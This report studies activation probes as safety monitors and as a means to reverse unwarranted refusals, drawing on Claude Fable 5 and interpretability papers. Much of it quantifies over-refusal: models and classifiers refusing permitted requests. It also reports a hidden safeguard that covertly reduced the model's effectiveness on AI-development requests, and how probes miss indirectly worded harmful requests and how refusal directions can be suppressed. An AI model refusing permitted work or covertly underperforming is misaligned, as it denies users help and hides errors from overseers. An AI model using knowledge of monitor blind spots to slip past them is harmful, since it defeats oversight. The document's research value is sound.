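# Using a language model's internal activations to correct wrongful refusals as well as to block harmful answers

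## How AI systems refuse, and what can be read from their activations

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text one piece at a time. The companies behind these assistants set policies that require them to refuse some requests, such as a request for working malware. Assistants sometimes mistakenly refuse harmless questions about lab results or computer security, and they sometimes answer requests that the policies forbid.

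Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all built detectors that catch forbidden answers by reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a conversation. These detectors serve only to block answers. The same activations might also show when a refusal was a mistake, which would let a system withdraw it.

### Where a refusal comes from

Some refusals come from the model itself. Once a model can produce fluent text, its developer trains it further on examples of requests it should decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of three models, describes doing this for biology with real and synthetic examples built around threat scenarios. The model generates these refusals as it does any other text, and no written rule inside it determines when they appear. This training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, because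 it may learn to react to wording that merely accompanied the harmful requests it saw. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) isolates such wording by deleting the openly harmful words from a training request and keeping the rest.

Other refusals come from a separate classifier, a program that runs alongside the model and sorts conversations into categories. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Refusals and fallback*, lists six Claude models with classifiers that can decline a request before the model starts its reply or partway through it. Developers can set up what Anthropic calls fallback, which sends a declined request to another Claude model. For example, when the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 fires, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

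Developers can easily confuse a refusal by the model with a block by a classifier. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) notes that both reach the developer's software under the same "refusal" label, and only a further field shows which classifier acted. But they need different fixes. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. If the model itself had been declining those questions, it would have continued to do so with the new classifier. Developers can also train a model to adjust how readily it refuses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative for users the company has flagged as high-risk.

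A guard model is a separate language model that reads a conversation and classifies it as allowed or not. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a written policy along with the content, so a developer can revise the policy without retraining the model. A probe is a small classifier that instead takes as input the activations of the model it protects, which are the numbers that model computes internally.

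Deployed systems often chain several classifiers in what engineers call a cascade, so a flag from a probe does not by itself cause a refusal. In two of the GPT-5.6 models, a suspicious internal pattern pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is not, the reply resumes. Anthropic similarly uses a probe to screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

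### Four outcomes, two errors

Whether a refusal is right depends on the policy that applies to the request. The policy either allows an answer or doesn't, and the system either answers or refuses, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | System answers | System refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy allows the request | Warranted answer | Unwarranted refusal |
| Policy disallows the request | Unsafe compliance | Warranted refusal |

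The two errors are unwarranted refusal, also called over-refusal or false refusal, and unsafe compliance. OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, show why both need to be measured. Unwarranted refusals of benign requests fell to 1.1%, from 8.3% for the earlier GPT-5.5, but unsafe replies to the most severe disallowed requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. However, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both errors at once, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

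Replies do not always fit the grid, because a model can decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest, or change the subject. For this reason, Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, had judges sort replies into complied, refused and deflected. Fallback is also hard to classify, because the user gets an answer, but from a weaker model.

### From activations to a score

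A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector (a list of typically thousands of numbers) for every token. These vectors are the activations. A token's vector also draws on the tokens before it, so the last token's vector can carry information about the whole request. The model computes these activations anyway, so reading them with a probe adds very little computation.

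Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, take the activations from a single layer near the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest probe on such a vector is linear:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector and w is a vector of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant added to that sum. The sigmoid function σ maps the total to a score between 0 and 1. A monitor acts if the score is at or above a threshold.

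Suppose a model had activations of only three numbers, and training had produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. A request with h = (1.2, 0.4, 0.8) gives

2.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.4, and σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80.

Another request, with h = (0.3, 0.9, 0.2), gives

0.6 − 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = −1.2, and σ(−1.2) ≈ 0.23.

A threshold of 0.5 flags the first request but not the second, and a threshold of 0.9 flags neither. The score depends on how far h extends along the direction of w, so the three numbers need not mean anything individually. This is why researchers speak of a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in a model's activations. Whether the two are distinct is important later in this report.

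The weights come from labelled examples. Karne trained probes on 3,000 prompts. Training adjusts w and b until examples with label 1 tend to score high and examples with label 0 tend to score low. It doesn't change the language model. The labels determine what the probe detects. Giving label 1 to harmful requests produces a probe for harm, while giving it to requests the model refused produces a probe for refusal, even with the same procedure and activations. The refusal probe will score a wrongly refused question about gardening chemicals as high as a rightly refused one about nerve agents. A probe is also specific to its model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ.

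A request has many tokens, so a probe needs a way to get one decision from many vectors. Karne's linear probe reads only the last token of the request, while the basic linear probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages over all tokens. If the two vectors above belonged to two tokens of a single request, the totals 1.4 and −1.2 would average to 0.1, for a score of about 0.52, whereas taking the higher total would give 0.80. At a threshold of 0.6, averaging would pass the request and taking the maximum would flag it. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage inside a long harmless document, so Kramár and colleagues tried probes that take a maximum. With a maximum, though, one stray token can trigger a false alarm. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic system that scores a reply while the model is still producing it. They train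 its probe on averages over a sliding window of recent tokens, so that a single odd value counts for less.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a blocking monitor sees 1,000 requests, of which the policy disallows 20.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Allowed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of allowed requests that the monitor flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The false-negative rate is the share of disallowed requests that it misses, here 4 of 20, or 20%. These two rates are the monitor's operating point at its current threshold. The base rate is the share of all requests that the policy disallows, here 2%.

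Because disallowed requests are rare, only about one in four flags is correct (16 of 65), even though the monitor correctly passes 95% of allowed requests. If 2 requests per thousand were disallowed instead of 20, with the same two error rates, only about one flag in 32 would be correct. This is why developers of deployed systems aim for false-positive rates far below 5%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

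The model also refuses some requests itself. Suppose that, of the requests the monitor passed, the model would refuse 3 of the 4 disallowed ones and 19 of the 931 allowed ones. The system as a whole then produces one unsafe compliance and 68 unwarranted refusals, 49 caused by the monitor and 19 by the model. A better threshold can reduce the 49 but not the 19, because a monitor that only blocks requests cannot reverse the model's refusals.

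Published false-positive rates depend on which requests are tested and what counts as a false positive. Kramár and colleagues measure the rate separately on several kinds of allowed traffic, including ordinary short prompts, very long ones, and hard negatives, which are allowed requests that resemble disallowed ones. A monitor can do well on short prompts and badly on hard negatives. Definitions also differ between companies, and even within one. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of benign requests that it blocks on purpose, and counts those blocks as false positives. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reserves the term for uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so deliberate blocks of benign requests no longer count.

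AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a monitor's performance independently of any threshold, as the probability that a random disallowed request scores above a random allowed one. The table's 20 disallowed and 980 allowed requests form 19,600 pairs; if the disallowed request scores higher in 18,620 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking.

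A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a particular threshold. Karne took 647 harmful requests, rewrote them at different levels of directness, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On the plainly worded versions, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.98 and caught 79%. On the indirect versions, its AUROC fell only to 0.91, but it caught just 43%. The probe still usually ranked harmful requests above benign ones, but more than half of the indirect requests scored below the high threshold needed to flag only 1% of benign prompts.

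### Two meanings of "calibrate"

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 80% of requests scoring 0.8 should really be disallowed. Probe scores are often miscalibrated, partly because the base rate of harmful requests differs between training and use. If a probe is calibrated on training data in which half the requests are harmful, a score of 0.8 there means odds of 4 to 1 that a request should be disallowed. In traffic like that in the table, where allowed requests outnumber disallowed ones by 49 to 1, the same score means odds of 4 to 49. Only about 7.5% of the requests that score 0.8 should then be disallowed, even if harmful and harmless requests each look exactly as they did in training. Karne notes that monitor scores are also known to be poorly calibrated when the inputs themselves change.

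Engineers also use "calibrate" to mean setting a threshold so that an error rate hits a target. To get a false-positive rate just under 1% on the table's traffic, they would sort the 980 allowed requests by score and set the threshold at the ninth-highest score. Cunningham and colleagues "calibrated" several of their classifiers in this sense, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

A threshold can be calibrated even when the scores are not. Squaring every score would turn 0.80 into 0.64 and 0.23 into 0.05, so scores that had matched observed frequencies no longer would. But the requests would stay in the same order, and a threshold of 0.25 would flag exactly the requests that 0.5 flagged before. Calibrating the threshold does require a sample that resembles the traffic the monitor will receive.

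"Calibrate" is also used more loosely, as when OpenAI promises in *Path to Astra* (2026) to "keep calibrating these safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions". Calibrating refusals, in the stricter sense, means adjusting when a system refuses so that unwarranted refusals and unsafe compliance both stay at chosen levels. A single blocking monitor with one threshold generally cannot do this, because choosing the threshold fixes one error rate and the other then depends on the monitor's quality. Keeping both rates low requires a better signal or a second control, and an obvious candidate for that control is a monitor that examines refusals and reverses the bad ones.

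Such a monitor would need to find evidence in the activations against the model's decision to refuse. Two findings offer some hope. Anthropic describes internal patterns that mark a request as harmful before the model has formulated any response, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* finds that the harmless requests a model refuses lie closer in activation space to the leftover wording of harmful training examples than the harmless requests it accepts do. The most direct test so far is less encouraging. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares 38 ways of reading harm from activations across 15 open models. Readings independent of the model's decision beat the model's own behaviour only on harmless requests that sound alarming, where one would expect many unwarranted refusals. But that gain came with false alarms on prompts styled like attempts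 to get around safeguards. It is therefore unclear whether a probe that can show an answer is unsafe can also show that a refusal was wrong.

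## What makes a refusal unwarranted, and what it costs

Whether a refusal is unwarranted depends on the applicable policy, not on whether the request was in fact harmless or the user meant well. The system usually cannot determine either of those, but developers can check a refusal against a written policy. The same refusal can therefore be correct in June and wrong in August if the provider changes its policy in between. This happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards the company revised several times in 2026.

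### Hard cases for the definition

Unwarranted refusals are easiest to identify when a harmless request contains alarming words. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program, and no provider forbids explaining that. Refusing is therefore a mistake by both the provider's policy and the user's own standard.

Dual-use work is harder, because the same request can come from people with opposite aims. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A policy cannot sort such requests by intent, so it has to use something the system can detect. Under the policy in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model may look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software.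 Attackers often lack the source code, so searching binaries is more commonly an offensive technique. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to search binaries, but refusing them is still warranted under the policy. The policy can also depend on who is asking, since Anthropic's verification programmes give vetted professionals looser safeguards.

The hardest case is the safety margin of benign requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that classifiers make mistakes and people try to trick them, so the company places the boundary well inside the range of benign requests. A harmful request then has to look very clearly safe to get through, and someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

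A margin block counts as a warranted refusal under the policy in force, because the provider chose to block such requests knowing that most were benign. To a user with an innocent question, it still looks like a plain mistake, and the user can't easily find out that it was deliberate. The notice that developers receive gives a category, such as biology, and a general explanation, which is not enough to tell a deliberate block from a mistake.

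One objection is that a provider could cut its rate of unwarranted refusals to zero by widening the margin until every block counted as intended, even though users would get less help. To expose this, the provider should also count benign requests refused for any reason. The first measure shows how well the system carries out its policy, and the second shows how much help users lose under that policy.

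A monitor that reverses refusals should act only on errors of the first sort, and margin blocks should be released only through a change of policy. If the monitor released margin blocks whenever a request looked harmless, it would remove the margin for the requests it exists to catch, which are harmful but look harmless.

### How often models refuse allowed requests

Systematic measurement of unwarranted refusals began with XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, so a model cannot do well by answering everything. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, expanded the approach to about 80,000 prompts by using language models to rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound alarming.

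Developers now run such tests before a release. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic used benign prompts on sensitive subjects from 16 policy areas in seven languages, along with harmful prompts from the same areas. It tested each model on its own and then with the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer site. This prompt is a set of standing instructions, including safety instructions, that precedes every conversation. In the table, a reply to a harmful prompt counts as unsafe if Anthropic did not grade the reply as harmless.

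| Model | Unwarranted refusals, model alone | Unwarranted refusals, claude.ai prompt | Unsafe replies, model alone | Unsafe replies, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |

In all four models, the added instructions reduced unsafe replies and increased unwarranted refusals. For Fable 5.1, the rate of unsafe replies fell by almost five percentage points and the rate of unwarranted refusals rose by 0.34 points. The trade-off is less favourable when few requests are disallowed. If 20 of every 1,000 requests were disallowed and these rates held, the instructions would prevent about one unsafe reply and cause about three unwarranted refusals. Real traffic would probably have fewer unwarranted refusals than that, since most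 of it is not about sensitive subjects. Anthropic also grades replies to harmful prompts strictly. For example, it marked down replies about illegal drugs that discouraged use but included procedural detail.

More importantly, Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that guard the models in production, so the table leaves out the blocks that Fable 5's users complained about. On its own, Fable 5 refused about one allowed prompt in 10,000. If that holds beyond the test set, nearly all the unwarranted refusals its users ran into came from the classifiers or the system prompt, and correcting the model's own decisions would have helped them very little.

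### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also gave a small group of vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train a competing one. In its own apps, a flagged request went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions had such a fallback. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with an unwarranted fallback.

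The broadest restriction was on biology. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. Without specific training for the task, Mythos 5 had outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could separate such work from ordinary biology, so it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. It argued that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, which would have been worse for users with no interest in biology.

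Another safeguard, hidden from users, covered requests about developing advanced AI models. The original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), described interventions to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such requests. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Within days of the launch, after strong criticism, the company apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead.

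Anthropic's documents confirm most of this. In the revised card, Anthropic states that the first version modified Claude's capabilities while it ran, and that a block with fallback has replaced it. In a statement from its developer account, which Willison also quoted, the company called the first version "invisible" and "the wrong tradeoff", though the card does not describe it as hidden. Anthropic explained that it originally chose an invisible safeguard because it could be narrower and cause very few false positives, whereas people can probe a visible one, so making it robust takes time.

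That argument has some merit, and Anthropic did warn that users might see more false positives after the change. But hiding a safeguard also hides its mistakes, because a user whose request it wrongly catches gets a poor answer and has no reason to report a block. Anthropic relies on such reports to narrow its safeguards, so it would have had less evidence of these mistakes, and outsiders would have had no way to check whether they were rare.

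The next revision made the classifiers stricter. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic also said the technique had only gotten Fable 5 to do routine defensive work, which several weaker models could do as well. If so, programmers faced more interruptions for a small gain in safety.

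When Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August, biology fallbacks fell by the 85% already described. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5. The new rules spell out exemptions for benign uses, and the retrained classifier distinguishes benign from dual-use questions more accurately. The 85% therefore reflects both a policy change and fewer errors, and the published figures do not separate the two. Anthropic has also described the figure inconsistently. In August it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the September model, it applied the figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

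Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic expects users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of the drop comes from letting users search source code for flaws, which Fable 5's policy had blocked. Those blocks were warranted under the old policy, so removing them does not show that the classifier became more accurate. Penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission, still triggers a fallback. Fable 5.1's safeguards are also still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, because Anthropic widened the safety margin to match Fable 5.1's greater cyber capabilities.

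The current version, Fable 5.2, keeps strong safeguards in both fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations doing security or biomedical work to Mythos, through verification programmes the company had recently expanded.

### From queries to sessions

Fable 5's launch figure counts sessions. Developers more often report errors per query, which makes a classifier look much less intrusive. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, and that its errors are independent of one another. The probability that a session of n queries meets at least one error is

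P = 1 − 0.9995ⁿ.

This gives about a 4.9% chance of interruption over 100 queries, and a 39% chance for an AI agent that makes 1,000 calls during a long task. To interrupt only 1% of 100-query sessions, the classifier would need an error rate of about 0.01% per query.

The 4.9% happens to be close to Anthropic's "less than 5%", but it does not explain that figure, because Fable 5's fallbacks included correct and deliberate blocks. The launch announcement also did not give a rate per query or a typical session length.

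Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. If 50 queries were wrongly flagged across 1,000 sessions of 100 queries each, independent errors would interrupt about 49 sessions. If the errors came in groups of ten, each within a single session, they would interrupt only five sessions, but the people in those sessions could hardly work. Fable 5's blocks probably cluster like this because they depend on subject matter. Bricken and colleagues also warn that the refused content stays in the conversation, so sending the same request again triggers another block. The average rate of wrongful blocks across all users is a poor guide to how often a toxicologist is blocked, and it can also hide differences between demographic groups.

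### What users, developers and evaluators lose

The clearest measurements of lost performance come from running the same model with and without its safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical work at a computer's command line, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5, which runs without the safeguards, and 84.3% for Fable 5, which runs with them. The safeguards sent 20.9% of Fable 5's trials to Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% when it did the whole test. They therefore removed 3.7 points of the underlying model's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8. The loss depends on the task, and on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, it was only 0.3 points. Both results include the effects of all blocks, warranted or not.

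Falling back to Opus makes a block less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic argues that this is far better than an outright refusal, and for everyday questions it surely is. It helps less when someone chose Fable 5 because Opus could not do the job. Users can also trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory.

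Users also pay for some blocked requests. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for a request that a classifier blocked before any output. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, it now charges for these requests if the biology, distillation or AI-development classifier blocked them. Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories, but a user whose harmless biology question is blocked still pays for it.

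Fallback creates extra work for developers who build products on Fable 5. In the setup that Bricken and colleagues describe, the developer's software has to request fallback with every call, including calls from retry buttons and from each agent in a group, because it can't be turned on for a whole account. If a call omits the request, the customer gets a refusal. Usage statistics will also be wrong if they record the model the software requested instead of the one that answered. Nobody has measured these burdens.

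*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects reports from several outside evaluators. Artificial Analysis reported fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%. Vals AI scored the model twice, once letting Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused and once counting each refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on its overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th.

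The same benchmark thus produces two very different results for Fable 5's scientific ability, and neither shows how capable the unguarded model is. This matters for safety too, because independent testers help the public judge how dangerous a model's capabilities are. Mythos 5 would have been the right model to test, but Anthropic had not released it publicly.

### Costs to safety

Critics often argue that strict safeguards leave defenders without help. Part of this claim can be measured. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older Claude models, used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, and checked how many of them the newer safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. Classifiers therefore do stop some defensive work. The test cannot show whether any security flaw stayed open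 longer as a result, because a defender might have fixed it with Opus or without AI.

Complaints about how often the safeguards interrupt people rest on weaker evidence. The Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* judged the visible filters "quite sensitive" based on examples users had shared online. People share the blocks that annoy them, so these examples can show that errors occur but not how often. The reaction to the hidden safeguard is better evidence of lost trust. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the safeguard "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who called it "shockingly hostile".

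Another common argument is that refused users will move to models with weaker safeguards, where no one monitors what they do. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Blocking work at that level barely slows dishonest users, and it inconveniences honest ones. The argument is weaker for tasks that only the strongest models can do, because users who leave lose that capability. No one knows how many users leave after an unwarranted refusal. To find out, a provider would have to track what blocked users do next and compare them with similar users whose requests went through.

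## Whether a model represents harm separately from its decision to refuse

A monitor could reverse some unwarranted refusals if the model's activations showed that the refused requests were harmless. That would work only if three claims are true:

1. A probe can read from the activations whether a request is harmful.
2. The harm signal is separate from the signal that leads the model to refuse.
3. On requests that the model wrongly refuses, the harm signal is more accurate than the refusal.

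A monitor could flag a refusal as possibly wrong when the harmfulness score read from the model's activations is low. If harm and refusal were a single signal, the score would be high whenever the model refused, and the monitor would never flag a refusal. If the signals were separate but the model represented wrongly refused requests as harmful, the monitor would miss those refusals.

Even if all three claims hold, a low score is only a reason to check the refusal against the policy, because policies also disallow some harmless requests.

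### The single refusal direction

Early work treated harm and refusal as one signal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found a direction in activation space that controls whether a chat model refuses. Suppressing this direction makes a model answer many requests it would otherwise have refused, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, such as a question about how to bake a cake.

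*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) follows their recipe with 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. The researchers record the activations at the last token of each prompt, average them within each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

r = (m_harmful − m_harmless) / ‖m_harmful − m_harmless‖

Here m_harmful and m_harmless are the two averages, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector.

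Researchers call r the refusal direction, but this recipe sorts prompts by whether they are harmful, not by whether the model refused them. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful prompts and answer nearly all ordinary ones, so the two ways of sorting give almost the same groups. The recipe therefore can't show whether r reflects harm, refusal or both.

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, one tracking harm and the other tracking refusal. Refused harmful requests would average (1, 1) and answered harmless requests (0, 0), so r would point diagonally, at about (0.71, 0.71). Along r, a refused harmful request would score 1.41 and an answered harmless one would score 0. A harmless request that the model refuses, at (0, 1), and a harmful request that it answers, at (1, 0), would both score 0.71. The direction would therefore separate the requests the model handles correctly, but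 it couldn't distinguish wrongful refusals from harmful answers.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, repeated the procedure on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and found almost no overlap between refused harmful requests and answered benign ones at layer 11. But those groups differ in both harm and refusal, so the result doesn't show which one the direction tracks.

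### Two places to read a request

To distinguish a model's representation of harm from its decision to refuse, researchers need to study its errors, where it refuses harmless requests or answers harmful ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts plainly worded requests into four groups: harmful requests the model refused, harmful requests it answered, harmless requests it refused and harmless requests it answered.

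They then compared activations at two tokens, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. The prompt is longer than the request because chat software adds formatting tokens to mark where the request ends. Zhao and colleagues chose these positions because they had noticed that the formatting tokens affect whether a model refuses. The request is already complete at the first position, so the second adds no information about what the user wants.

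At each position, they used the refused harmful requests and the answered harmless requests to define two clusters. They then checked which cluster the model's errors were closer to. Zhao and colleagues express this in one analysis as a difference between two cosines:

Δ(h) = cos(h, c_harmful) − cos(h, c_harmless)

Here h is a request's activation vector, and c_harmful and c_harmless represent the two clusters. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A positive Δ means the request is closer to the refused harmful requests.

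| Model's error | Closer to, at the request's last token | Closer to, at the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless request | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |
| Answers a harmful request | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |

The model's activations group requests by harm at the end of the request, but by the model's decision at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring tokens, and the last token of the request was the only one where wrongly refused and wrongly answered requests both grouped by harm in every model they tested. A probe trained to detect harm could therefore mostly detect refusal if its designers read the activations a few tokens too late.

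Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping at the end of the prompt might still reflect harm, because the model's representation of the request could change while it processes the formatting. A harmless request would then be grouped with the harmful ones because the model had come to represent it as harmful, and the model would refuse it for that reason. Clustering alone can't rule this out, so they also changed the activations directly to see how the model's answers changed.

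### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, both at the last token of the request. They took the refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Two directions with a low cosine similarity may still do the same thing, so researchers have to test what each one does. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, show that directions at right angles are not always independent when researchers intervene on them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several refusal directions that point different ways and finds that strengthening any of them increases refusals of both harmful and benign requests.

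Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests makes the model refuse, so this test can't distinguish the two. We would expect this result if representing a request as harmful normally leads to a refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a task they called reply inversion, in which a harmful request calls for a positive reply. They put the request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

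| Request in the question | No steering | Change to harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | "No" |
| Making a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | "No" |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model represents the request, while the refusal direction triggers refusal phrases without changing the model's judgement of harm.

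The wording of the test weakens the second half of that conclusion. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but Zhao and colleagues also count it as a refusal word. When the model still answers "No" about the cake after they add the refusal direction, its assessment of harm may be unchanged, or the direction may be pushing it towards negative words. The bomb example suggests that such a push exists, because the refusal direction changes a correct "Certainly" to "No" and is unlikely to have made a bomb seem harmless. Answering "No" to a question is also different from declining to answer it. Neutral labels, such as A for harmful and B for harmless, would avoid the problem.

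The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger. Adding this direction to the model's activations changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", the opposite of what a push towards refusal would do. The same direction makes the model refuse ordinary harmless requests, so it doesn't just make the model more agreeable. The simplest explanation of both effects is that the direction represents harm, which is the signal a monitor would need.

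### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a classifier called Latent Guard, which labels a request harmful or harmless according to which cluster its activations fall in. They tested it on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2, which came out between July 2023 and June 2024 and are old by the standards of late 2026.

In the paper's tests, Latent Guard performed about as well overall as Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, and better in some cases. In a test of unsafe compliance on Qwen2, for example, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, against 17.8% for Llama Guard. The paper also reports that Latent Guard was particularly effective at recognising wrongly refused requests as harmless.

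However, a classifier can easily beat the model's behaviour on wrongly refused requests, because the model is wrong about all of them by definition. A classifier that called everything harmless would score 100% on these requests, but a monitor built on it would also override every correct refusal. The third claim is therefore useful only in a stricter form, which requires the harm score to be lower for unwarranted refusals than for warranted ones among all the requests a model refuses.

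The clustering results suggest that this stricter version holds for the requests Zhao and colleagues used, since the refused harmless requests fell on the harmless side and the refused harmful requests defined the harmful side. But those harmful requests were plainly worded, and so the easiest to recognise. A deployed monitor would also see harmful requests written to look innocent. If the model correctly refused one of these but the request had a low harm score, the monitor would flag the refusal as a mistake.

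Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This is a problem for a monitor that reverses refusals, because a probe trained mostly on violence and malware might give a low score to a dangerous chemistry request unlike any of its training examples. The model's refusal, which depends on a more general signal, could be more reliable than the probe.

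### When harmless requests are represented as harmful

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) challenge the third claim more directly in *ProSafePrune*. They trained probes to separate harmful from safe requests at each layer, then applied the probes to harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to kill the lights in a room.

In the early layers, the probes rated these requests as likely to be harmful, as their vocabulary would suggest. The ratings fell in the middle layers, where the model has combined the words into an overall meaning. In the deeper layers, they rose again in Llama-2-7B but stayed much lower in Llama-3-8B. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 38.5% of the requests in PHTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, while Llama-3-8B refused 10.5%.

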